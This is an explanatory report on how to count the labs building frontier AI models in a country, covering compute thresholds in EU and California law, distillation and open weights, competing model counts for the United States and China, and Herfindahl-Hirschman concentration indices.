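# How many labs in a country build frontier AI models, and what the number means for forecasts

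## Labs, frontier models and the progress of a country

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in the world at a given date. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting text, interpreting images and writing software. In the field, a "lab" is any organisation that trains its own general-purpose models, whether a company, a division of a company, a university group or a public institute. The number of labs in a country and how far their models trail the world's best affect how fast the country's AI is likely to improve and how confidently anyone can predict that improvement.

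Most AI companies are not labs. The research organisation Epoch AI chose developers that treat training their own models as a core part of the business for the first phase of its company database. Its *AI Companies Documentation* has separate categories for firms that build products on other companies' models, rent out computing power, make chips or sell training data. A lab also does not have to be a business. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers.

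### How a lab makes a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units and the connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer errors on a very large set of examples.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect data, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, they run the network through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training then refines. Developers may train the model further on examples from a particular field, and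 they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones. The reward can come from human raters or, for tasks with verifiable answers such as mathematics problems, from an automatic check. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the American lab Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

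Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares it to the number of bead movements on an abacus. Several laws use 10^26 operations as a threshold. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that number, while a hundred thousand such chips running continuously would need less than twelve days.

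Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A leading lab's total computing bill is far larger because it also covers research and running finished models for customers. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, as Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

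Labs need chips for research because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. Researchers propose changes and write the code, and the chips run the tests, so a shortage of either holds back the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, expresses this with an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

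"Software progress" here means improvement in algorithms and methods. If two labs have equal staff but one has a tenth of the other's research compute, the equation implies that it will progress at about 35 percent of its rival's pace. It would need between six and seven times as many researchers to match that pace. The exponents are one modeller's choice, but gaps in compute this large exist. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). "Research labour" now includes AI systems as well as people, since labs increasingly use their own systems to build the next ones, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes. A lab with more chips can run more of these systems, which could widen the gap further.

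### Where the line for a frontier model lies

Lawmakers mostly define frontier models by training compute. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10^25, above which regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk. A developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

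A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. First, more models pass it. No model on the market had reached 10^26 operations when the Biden administration adopted that figure in 2023, but *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado) cites a projection of roughly 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those will be far behind the best models of their time. Second, better algorithms let a lab reach the frontier with less compute. In December 2026 the Chinese technology site IT Home reported that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*).

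For forecasting, it makes more sense to define the frontier by capability, as the highest level that any model in the world has reached at a given date. A frontier model is one at or near that level, so a model can drop out of the category without changing, because another lab has built a better one.

### Open weights and distillation

Labs can learn from one another's work, and two of the ways they do this make it much harder to count a country's independent sources of progress.

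The first is the release of open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reserves the term "open-weight" for models whose parameters anyone can download, modify and fine-tune. Closed models run only on computers that the lab controls or authorises, and customers reach them through an app or a programming interface. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, calls a model open source only if its training data and code are released as well. The choice between open and closed is a business policy, and labs change it. Meta's chief executive published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but the company later backed away from them. The Chinese company Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek, also Chinese, succeeded with open weights. An organisation that downloads an open-weight model can skip pre-training, the stage that needs the most chips, and still offer a good product.

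Distillation, in the common sense of the term, doesn't require access to a model's weights. A lab sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Epoch AI reviews the example of DeepSeek's R1, which served as the teacher for several smaller models. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. The largest student scored 72.6 percent and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent. A student can therefore come close to its teacher on a given test, but smaller students fall further behind. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the benchmarks for which their makers optimised them, and a leading lab can keep its best model private. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for part of a tenfold disadvantage in compute, but probably not all of it.

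### The national frontier

The national frontier is the highest capability that any lab in one country has reached at a given date. If a country has *n* labs, and *cᵢ(t)* is the capability of lab *i*'s best model at time *t*, then

F(t) = max{c₁(t), c₂(t), …, cₙ(t)}

Analysts already draw the world's frontier this way. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) plots a stepped line that follows the best score of any publicly available proprietary model. For each new open-weight release, he then measures how many days earlier the line reached the same score. He adds that labs may have reached these scores sooner with private models, so a line based on public releases can show progress later than it happened.

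A maximum behaves very differently from an average. For example, in an invented country with three labs, lab A gains a steady 2.5 points a month on a capability scale.

| Lab | Score in January | Score a year later | Months behind A in January | Months behind A a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 130 | – | – |
| B | 97.5 | 110 | 1 | 8 |
| C | 95 | 105 | 2 | 10 |

The national frontier rises by 30 points, while the average lab gains 17.5. Two of the three labs have fallen badly behind the leader, but F(t) does not reflect this. If Lab C had closed in February, the national frontier would have followed the same path, provided that Lab A did not depend on C's ideas or staff.

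### Three questions about the number of labs

The question "How many AI labs does this country have?" can mean at least three things, and people arguing about national strength often shift from one meaning to another.

The number of labs can mean how many are able to build a competent model, one that does useful work across many tasks. This count tends to be the largest of the three because published research, open weights and distillation have all made such models easier to build.

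The count can also mean the number of labs near the world's best, which depends on the cut-off and on labs abroad. In the invented country, A and B both count if labs may be up to nine months behind the best, but only A counts if the limit is six months. If a foreign lab had reached 160 points and A kept to its steady pace, A would need another year to match it, and the country might have no lab near the frontier.

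The count can also mean the number of labs that could plausibly take the lead, but a lab's high score today is weak evidence that it could. Epoch AI lists three ways for a lab with little compute to keep up: inventing better methods faster than its rivals, copying their methods, or training on their models' outputs. Only the first gives it a real chance of overtaking them. Even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the rival would move on in that time. Catching up still helps, because a lab that is close behind needs a smaller breakthrough to get in front.

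Judging who could lead therefore means looking at a lab's resources as well as its current model. The forecasting company FutureSearch ranks companies on model quality, data, compute, talent and the automation of research (*Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*). New labs are hard to count. Ineffable Intelligence, which the former DeepMind researcher David Silver founded in late 2025, raised $1.1 billion before it had released any model. It would count as zero under the first two questions but might deserve a small probability under the third. In its forecasts for new labs, FutureSearch treats matching the established leaders as far harder than leading the open-weight category, and allows for the chance that another company buys the lab first.

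Counts of frontier labs in the United States can differ widely. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) includes Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI among the country's model makers, but describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Why a forecaster cares

A few leading companies do most of the frontier work in the United States, while a large and changing group of labs builds competitive models in China. Some of these Chinese labs came from unlikely companies, such as a hedge fund and a food-delivery company.

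These structures could produce different rates of progress. A country with more labs makes more attempts at its best model and has more chances that one lab finds something the others missed. But the labs also divide the country's chips and researchers among themselves. If Epoch AI is right that compute matters most in determining who can compete at the frontier, a country could have many labs but none with enough compute.

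The number of labs also affects how uncertain a forecast is. If one lab is far ahead of the others in its country, a forecast for the country is close to a forecast for that company, including its finances and management. Gul argues that having several labs leaves China with no single point of failure and makes surprises more likely. The claim about failure holds only to the extent that the labs can fail independently. If they all depend on the same foreign chips or distil the same foreign models, one policy change abroad could slow them all.

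Finally, the structure determines how much a single company's decision matters. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that labs adopt common limits on the capability of their models and commit not to cross each limit until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Suppose lab A in the invented country makes such a commitment alone and stops, while B continues at its own pace of 12.5 points a year. If A stops in January, B catches up in about two and a half months and the national frontier starts to rise again. If A stops a year later, B needs about nineteen months to catch up, or longer if its progress had come from distilling A's models.

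## Deciding which organisations count

Anyone who counts a country's labs has to decide how large or how good a model must be to count as frontier, whether to count labs that share weights or an owner separately, which country a multinational lab belongs to, and how to treat models nobody outside the lab has seen. Analysts make these choices differently, and their counts differ enough to change which country has the most labs.

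### Fixed and moving thresholds

The easiest bar to state is a fixed amount of training compute, but more models clear it every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how many. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training models for release. They then divided that share between large and small models in the proportions they found in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts were:

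| Year | Models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The estimate of 165 models in 2028 is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 103 to 306. The table also exaggerates the contrast a little, because the two middle columns are running totals and the last column isn't. But the number of models added above 10^25 each year also grows, from about 32 in 2026 to 48 in 2028.

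The last column stays flat because its threshold moves with the largest run. If every lab's training budget quadruples, so does the largest run, and the same number of runs remain within a factor of ten of it. The count changes only when compute becomes more concentrated or more evenly spread. Kumar and Manning's model includes the share of all training compute that goes into the year's largest run. If that share is 50 percent, at most two developers could carry out a run of that size, compared with up to twenty if it is 5 percent.

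Epoch AI's *AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that was in the top 10 by training compute when it came out (another page of its documentation uses the top 5). There are only ten places at any time, so one country can gain a place only if another loses one. The same is true of the top of any leaderboard. A definition based on distance from the best model, such as being within six months of it, doesn't fix how many models qualify.

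### How many companies the laws cover

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both set fixed compute thresholds, so the companies that meet each threshold can be counted, but neither count gives the number of labs in a country.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows that the European rules apply to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A Chinese lab that sells only at home falls outside them, however good its models are. The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, according to the official guidelines that PPC Land (2025) reproduces.

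The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says that companies above the line must notify the Commission, but published counts of these companies are vague. The Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says only that its safety chapter is relevant to a "small number of providers". Kumar and Manning cite an Epoch AI count of about 30 public models above 10^25 in April 2025. Some labs had released several of these, so the number of companies must have been well below 30, though it has probably risen since. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the line within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

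The Commission published a list of companies that signed the Code of Practice in August 2025, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025). The list doesn't show which labs are above the threshold, because signing is voluntary and makers of smaller models can sign the chapters on transparency and copyright.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

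Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of such companies at "a handful". *SB 53 FAQs*, written in 2025 about an earlier draft of the bill, says that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained models above the compute threshold. That can't be a complete list of frontier labs, since it leaves out Google and Anthropic, but it shows how little labs disclose about their training runs.

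Outside estimates of compute don't settle the matter either. Epoch AI grades its estimates, and those it labels "likely" could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If it gave a model a "likely" estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be below the European threshold or above the Californian one.

Anthropic is hard to classify because most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that the company's statement is consistent with its Mythos and Fable models having used more. One model above that threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer, so Anthropic could still qualify.

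The Californian count may also change for reasons unrelated to AI progress. Brookings mentions a concern that companies will keep training runs just below the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend updates, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

### Why two counts put different countries first

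Two analyses of Epoch AI's data disagree about whether the United States or China released more models in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts 50 American models, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper about AI supply chains, counts 79 Chinese and 68 American models out of 164.

Stanford HAI uses only the models that Epoch AI labels "notable". In Epoch AI's rules as of June 2026, a model needs to meet just one of these criteria:

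- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million, or above 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- historical significance;
- a judgement by Epoch AI's staff that the model is as notable as the others.

This is an editorial selection, and some of its thresholds move. If the most expensive model cost $500 million, for instance, the training-cost threshold would be $5 million. The rules also change. When Kumar and Manning described them in April 2025, a model needed only 1,000 citations, and the cost threshold was a fixed $1 million.

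Akimitsu calls the 164 models "frontier models" and cites Epoch AI, but does not say how they were selected. They can't be the models that Epoch AI marks as frontier, because Epoch AI's guide to the database lists only 138 for all years combined. They can't be the notable models either, since Stanford HAI counts only 95 for 2025.

Another of Epoch AI's labels, for models that took or may have taken at least 10^23 FLOP to train, fits much better. It covers 521 models. Akimitsu's totals for 2022 to July 2026 add up to 506 (30, 121, 168, 164 and 23). Very few models used that much compute before 2022 (Kumar and Manning found nine in Epoch AI's notable set), so the numbers nearly match, and Akimitsu almost certainly counted models above 10^23 FLOP.

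A threshold of 10^23 FLOP is low for a frontier model. It is a thousandth of California's, and a cluster that needed twelve days to perform 10^26 operations would reach it in about 17 minutes. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*, which draws on the same Epoch AI data, training a model with 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A cheap model with few users and no record-breaking results can therefore count towards Akimitsu's total but not Stanford HAI's.

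Between 2023 and 2025, the number of notable models fell from 119 to 95, while the number in Akimitsu's set rose from 121 to 164.

The larger set includes 49 more Chinese models than the notable set, but only 18 more American ones. This gap probably partly reflects real differences between the countries.

Stanford HAI finds that American models still tend to use more training compute than Chinese ones, so more of the Chinese models are likely to exceed 10^23 FLOP without being labelled notable.

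The way Epoch AI gathered the data may also affect the counts. For the compute-based set, its team searched non-English media and leaderboards, focusing particularly on Chinese sources. Our World in Data warns that the search may have missed secretive proprietary models, which would lower the American total more, since the leading American labs disclose so little. Stanford HAI also used an earlier snapshot, from 12 February 2026, while Akimitsu's figures are from July. Epoch AI can take months to add less prominent models, so the later data will include more of them.

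Both results can be right, because the United States released more of the models that Epoch AI considers important, while China released more models above a modest size. Stanford HAI's count is more useful for forecasting the national frontier, but both analyses count models, and a country's total is a poor guide to how many labs it has. For example, OpenAI alone released 19 of the 95 notable models.

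### From models to developers

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) incidentally provides a count of developers. Kauk put a survey question about the dangers of AI to models on OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to models from many companies. Kauk downloaded the catalogue on 5 November 2026, removed duplicates and specialised models, such as those for coding or role-play, and kept the models that gave usable answers. That left 241 models from 33 developers, of which 17 were American, 13 Chinese and 3 from elsewhere.

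Kauk took each developer's name from the model's identifier on OpenRouter and merged "meta-llama" with "meta", which would otherwise have counted as two American developers. The method doesn't check who did the original training, so some of the 33 developers may have only fine-tuned another company's model. It also misses any lab that doesn't offer its models there.

Stricter lists are much shorter. DemandSphere's *State of Frontier AI*, a tracker curated by a software vendor, lists eight American labs and seven Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta as the frontier developers with the most resources.

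| Source | Basis for inclusion | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kauk | General-purpose model on OpenRouter | 17 | 13 | 3 |
| DemandSphere | Vendor's own selection | 8 | 7 | Labs in France and Canada |
| Epoch AI | Most computing resources | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| *SB 53 FAQs* | Publicly known to have passed California's compute line in 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

China has almost as many labs as the United States on the two looser lists and none on the two stricter ones. DemandSphere's list is the weakest evidence here because it depends on what one vendor chose to track, but the overall pattern holds without it.

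### Labs that share weights, teachers or owners

Suppose a country has five organisations with good models. Lab P trained its model from scratch. Q fine-tuned P's open weights. R trained its own network on answers from P's model. S is a second research division of P's parent company. T trained its model from scratch without help from P. A directory would list five developers, but a forecaster looking for independent chances of a breakthrough might count only P and T, with R and S as doubtful cases.

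Public data can identify some of the organisations like Q. Epoch AI's database has a field for the model a developer started from, and it is filled in for 709 of the 3,731 entries. Many of those developers may have started from their own earlier models, so the figure is not a count of developers that built on someone else's. Cases like R are harder to find because the database has no field for a teacher model, and a lab that copied a rival's outputs may not want to say so.

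Fine-tuning can bring a company under the law. JD Supra's *California SB 53* advises companies to add up the compute for every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified. Kumar and Manning note that the European rules could apply to companies that modify other developers' models, which would raise the legal count above their forecast.

Analysts also disagree about whether to count divisions of the same company separately. Epoch AI lists Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as separate organisations, while Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's work under Google when it ranks organisations. For forecasting, a useful test is who decides how the chips and researchers are used. Two divisions may pursue different ideas, but they are not as independent as two companies if the same managers can move all the chips to one division or stop both.

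### Which country a lab belongs to

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent company, so its models count as British or American depending on whether nationality follows the lab's headquarters or its parent. Stanford HAI's stated rule assigns a model to every country where at least one author's institution is based, so the same model can count twice. Poleg's chart of training compute by country avoids double counting by dividing a multinational model equally among its countries. Epoch AI records the country of the developing organisation, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists the United Kingdom as that country for DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro.

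Stanford HAI's results are hard to reconcile with its rule. It lists 12 notable models from Google in 2025, including DeepMind's, but only one from the United Kingdom. Many DeepMind researchers work in London, so the United Kingdom should have had more under a strict reading of the rule. Stanford HAI probably counted most of Google's models as American only.

If all 12 moved to Britain, the American total would drop from 50 to 38, still ahead of China's 30, and the British total could rise from 1 to as many as 13. The United States would still have OpenAI and Anthropic, so its best model would be about as good as before, but Britain would go from having no lab near the frontier to having one of the strongest in the world.

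For most forecasts, forecasters can reasonably assign a lab to its parent company's country, because the parent controls the money and the chips. But those forecasting British regulation or the loss of researchers from London should count DeepMind as British and state that they have done so.

### Models the public has not seen

Epoch AI includes some unreleased models, but only if reliable documentation shows that they exist. A model that a lab keeps secret is missing from Epoch's database and from every count based on it. Anthropic writes that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs", and according to *My picture of the present in AI*, the best internal models are probably ahead of the public ones.

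Including unreleased models hardly affects the count of established labs, since OpenAI is one lab whether or not it has a better model in reserve. It matters more for new labs and for any lab that stops releasing its best work. Kauk's method requires a model that customers can use, so it would leave out a company that kept its model for its own research. California's definition covers a developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run. A start-up such as Ineffable Intelligence could therefore count as a frontier developer months before it had anything to release, although the public might not know that the run had begun.

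## Measuring how concentrated development is

A list of developers gives the same weight to OpenAI, which released 19 notable models in 2025, as to a research institute that released one. Economists have the same problem when they count the firms in a market, and many of them use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) to deal with it. To calculate it, they take each producer's share of some total, square the shares and add them up. If *sᵢ* is the share of lab *i*, written as a fraction, then

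HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The score is 10,000 when a single lab produces everything and close to zero when there are many tiny labs. Because the shares are squared, large labs contribute far more to the score than small ones.

An index of 2,500 doesn't mean much on its own, so analysts often convert it:

effective number of labs = 10,000 / HHI

The effective number of labs is the number of equal-sized labs that would give the same index. Akimitsu traces this interpretation to a 1969 work by the economist Morris Adelman. If four labs each have a quarter of the total, the index is 2,500 and the effective number is 4. If one lab has 70 percent and three others have 10 percent each, the index is 5,200 and the effective number is 1.9.

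The index depends on both the number of labs and the inequality between them. Since the average share is always 1/*n*, the formula can also take this form, where *v* is the variance of the shares:

HHI = 10,000 × (1/n + n × v)

The 1/*n* term is the score that *n* equal labs would have, and the *n* × *v* term is what inequality adds. Another common measure, the Gini coefficient, captures only inequality, so it is zero for both two equal labs and twenty equal labs. Their HHIs are 5,000 and 500, which makes the HHI more useful for comparing countries. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses both measures to study downloads of open models.

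American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023. They use this threshold to review mergers, and it has no particular meaning for the speed of AI progress.

### Notable models by organisation

Stanford HAI charts the 20 organisations with the most notable models in 2025. Eight of them are American and ten are Chinese.

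| American organisation | Models | Chinese organisation | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | Alibaba | 11 |
| Google | 12 | DeepSeek | 4 |
| Anthropic | 7 | Tsinghua University | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | ByteDance | 3 |
| Meta | 3 | Moonshot | 3 |
| University of Illinois | 3 | Z.ai | 3 |
| Nvidia | 2 | MiniMax | 2 |
| Allen Institute for AI | 1 | Ant Group | 1 |
| | | Baidu | 1 |
| | | CUHK Shenzhen Research Institute | 1 |
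| **Total** | **52** | **Total** | **33** |

The squares of the American counts add up to 602. Dividing by 52² and multiplying by 10,000 gives an HHI of 2,226, or 4.5 effective labs. The Chinese counts give an HHI of 1,717, or 5.8 effective labs, so by this measure development is somewhat less concentrated in China.

The difference is fragile, though. About half of it comes from the 1/*n* term, because the chart includes ten Chinese organisations and only eight American ones. A chart of the top 15 or top 30 could have a different ratio.

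The chart also counts joint models more than once. Its American entries add up to 52 and its Chinese entries to 33, while Stanford HAI's national totals are 50 and 30. Universities are probably the main reason for the difference. Stanford HAI attributes one notable model in 2025 to academia alone and five to collaborations between universities and companies, but universities and their institutes have nine entries on the chart. Most of these must be for models that a company or another university helped build.

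Leaving the universities out raises the American index to 2,470 and the Chinese index to 2,168, or 4.0 and 4.6 effective labs. China still has more effective labs, but the gap shrinks from 1.3 labs to about half a lab, which is too small for a forecaster to rely on.

### Worldwide indices

Akimitsu calculates an index of about 490 for the world's developers in 2025, equivalent to about 20 equal labs. This worldwide figure also shows roughly how concentrated development is within the United States and China. If each lab belongs to only one country, the world index is the sum of each country's squared share multiplied by that country's own index. China had 48 percent of the models in Akimitsu's data and the United States 41 percent, and the squares of these shares add up to about 0.40. Even if labs in other countries contributed nothing to the 490, the Chinese and American indices would average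 only about 1,200, or about eight equal labs each.

That is well above the 4.5 and 5.8 from Stanford HAI's chart, probably because Akimitsu's lower bar for inclusion lets in more developers.

Akimitsu also calculates an index by country instead of by lab. It rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to a fall from 3.4 effective countries to 1.8. Akimitsu attributes the rise to a consolidation of capability in the United States and China, but much of it depends on very little data. The counts for 2025, the last full year, imply an index between 4,040 and 4,150. The 2026 figure, which Akimitsu calls provisional, covers only 23 models released up to July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 models among three countries gives exactly 5,539. If two of the leading country's 16 models had come from the runner-up instead, the index would have been 4,934.

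### Releases, computing power, usage and revenue

The results change a great deal depending on what the labs have shares of.

| What the shares measure | Who is included | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | Eight American organisations | 2,226 | 4.5 |
| Notable models, 2025 | Five American labs | 2,779 | 3.6 |
| Computing power, December 2025 | The same five labs | 2,219 | 4.5 |
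| Notable models, 2025 | Ten Chinese organisations | 1,717 | 5.8 |
| Model calls on public clouds, first half of 2025 | Chinese cloud companies | at least 3,419 | at most 2.9 |
| Usage on OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 | Developers worldwide | at least 1,149 | at most 8.7 |
| Annual revenue | 34 AI start-ups | at least 3,960 | at most 2.5 |

Computing power is the most relevant of these for forecasting, since it limits how many experiments a lab can run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American labs, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

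| Lab | Chips, December 2025 | Share of the five labs' chips | Share of the five labs' notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% | 26% (all of Google) |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% | 15% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% | 7% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 10% | 11% |

The five labs had more equal shares of computing power than of releases. Meta, for instance, had 16 percent of the chips but 7 percent of the notable models. The compute index can't fall below 2,000 with five labs, so 2,219 is close to an even split. Including smaller American labs would lower the index.

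The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, whose 90 percent range runs from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million chips. At the top of that range, with the other labs at their central estimates, the index would be about 2,450, or 4.1 effective labs.

These figures also include the chips that run models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget that year on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). So OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in research compute was probably smaller than its lead in total chips.

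The shares have changed since then. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If each company's capacity grew as fast as its spending, Anthropic's would rise from 68 percent of OpenAI's to 91 percent in a year.

No comparable calculation is possible for China. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that Epoch AI has started with the largest American developers because it knows that industry better. Epoch's separate company database has no formal selection criteria, so adding up the Chinese firms in it would not give a national total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, but does not break the total down by lab. Poleg's *Where frontier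 AI compute is concentrated* breaks down training compute only by country.

For China, usage is easier to measure than computing power. In the first half of 2025, ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, handled 49 percent of calls to language models on China's public clouds, Alibaba Cloud 27 percent and Baidu 17 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by Yicai Global (2025). Cheng's *How ByteDance's Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China's MaaS market* puts Volcano Engine's share for the full year at 49.5 percent.

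This makes China look far more concentrated than the release counts do. But the shares are for cloud companies, not labs, so a customer who runs a DeepSeek model on Alibaba's cloud presumably adds to Alibaba's share. IDC also leaves out ByteDance's own apps, including its popular chatbot Doubao. Counting them would make ByteDance's share even larger.

OpenRouter's usage figures are very different. Akimitsu finds that no company had even a fifth of the usage there in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that six of the ten most-used models at one point that month were Chinese, made by Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. ByteDance isn't among them, despite its position on China's clouds, and neither Tencent nor Xiaomi appears on Stanford HAI's chart.

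Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter for their own study but judged its range of models and users too narrow. They also found that its figures favour models that customers can't easily get elsewhere. Many customers of OpenAI or Google don't need to go through OpenRouter, so its low index probably reflects the platform more than the industry.

Longpre and colleagues instead used downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They found that concentration among developers fell sharply after 2022 and began to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models gained users. Downloads are also an imperfect measure, because many people download a copy that someone else has compressed or converted. Three groups that specialise in making these copies had more than 22 percent of recent downloads, although they hadn't trained the original models. Download counts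 leave out closed models too, including nearly all the best American ones.

Concentration is highest when measured by revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic take 89 percent of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to an analysis by The Information reported in The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. Even an equal split between the two would give an index of 3,960. This isn't an index for the United States, because it excludes Google and Meta, which aren't start-ups. A large share of revenue also doesn't mean that a lab can cover its costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together burn through more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training.

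### Why capability is hard to divide into shares

The ideal index for predicting a country's best model would measure how concentrated capability is. But capability scores don't add up to a total the way chips or dollars do, and most capability scales have no natural zero.

Suppose three labs have scores of 130, 110 and 105. Treating these as shares of their total, 345, gives an index of 3,363, or 3.0 effective labs. If the makers of the scale subtract 100 from every score, the labs have 30, 10 and 5 points, and the index rises to 5,062, or 2.0 effective labs, even though the labs haven't changed.

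One way to measure concentration is to count the labs that reach the frontier and check how long their models stay there. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* does this with a frontier based on quality and price, which includes a model if no cheaper model is as good. The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and models typically stayed there for only a few months. A small, cheap model can qualify, so the count is not the number of developers competing to build the world's best model.

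A forecaster could also use the share of months in which each lab had the country's best model. Months add up to a total, so the HHI works properly. If one lab led for nine months of a year and another for three, the index would be 6,250, or 1.6 effective labs. A lab that was always a close second would still have a share of zero.

### What a concentration index leaves out

An index of releases ignores how good each model is. If OpenAI had released 10 notable models in 2025 rather than 19, dropping only minor ones, the American index would have fallen from 2,226 to 1,844. The effective number of labs would have risen from 4.5 to 5.4, even though every lab's best model stayed the same. In China, Alibaba's 11 models account for about two-thirds of the index. A rival that released only one model would count for less than Alibaba, even if that model were the best in the world.

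A high index also doesn't prove that the largest company has market power, meaning the ability to keep prices high without losing customers. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers from weaker ones. Volcano Engine has about half of China's cloud market for models, yet it entered in 2024 with prices 99.3 percent below the usual level, according to Cheng, and competitors soon made similar cuts. The OECD describes the world market for models as highly oligopolistic, but its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026.

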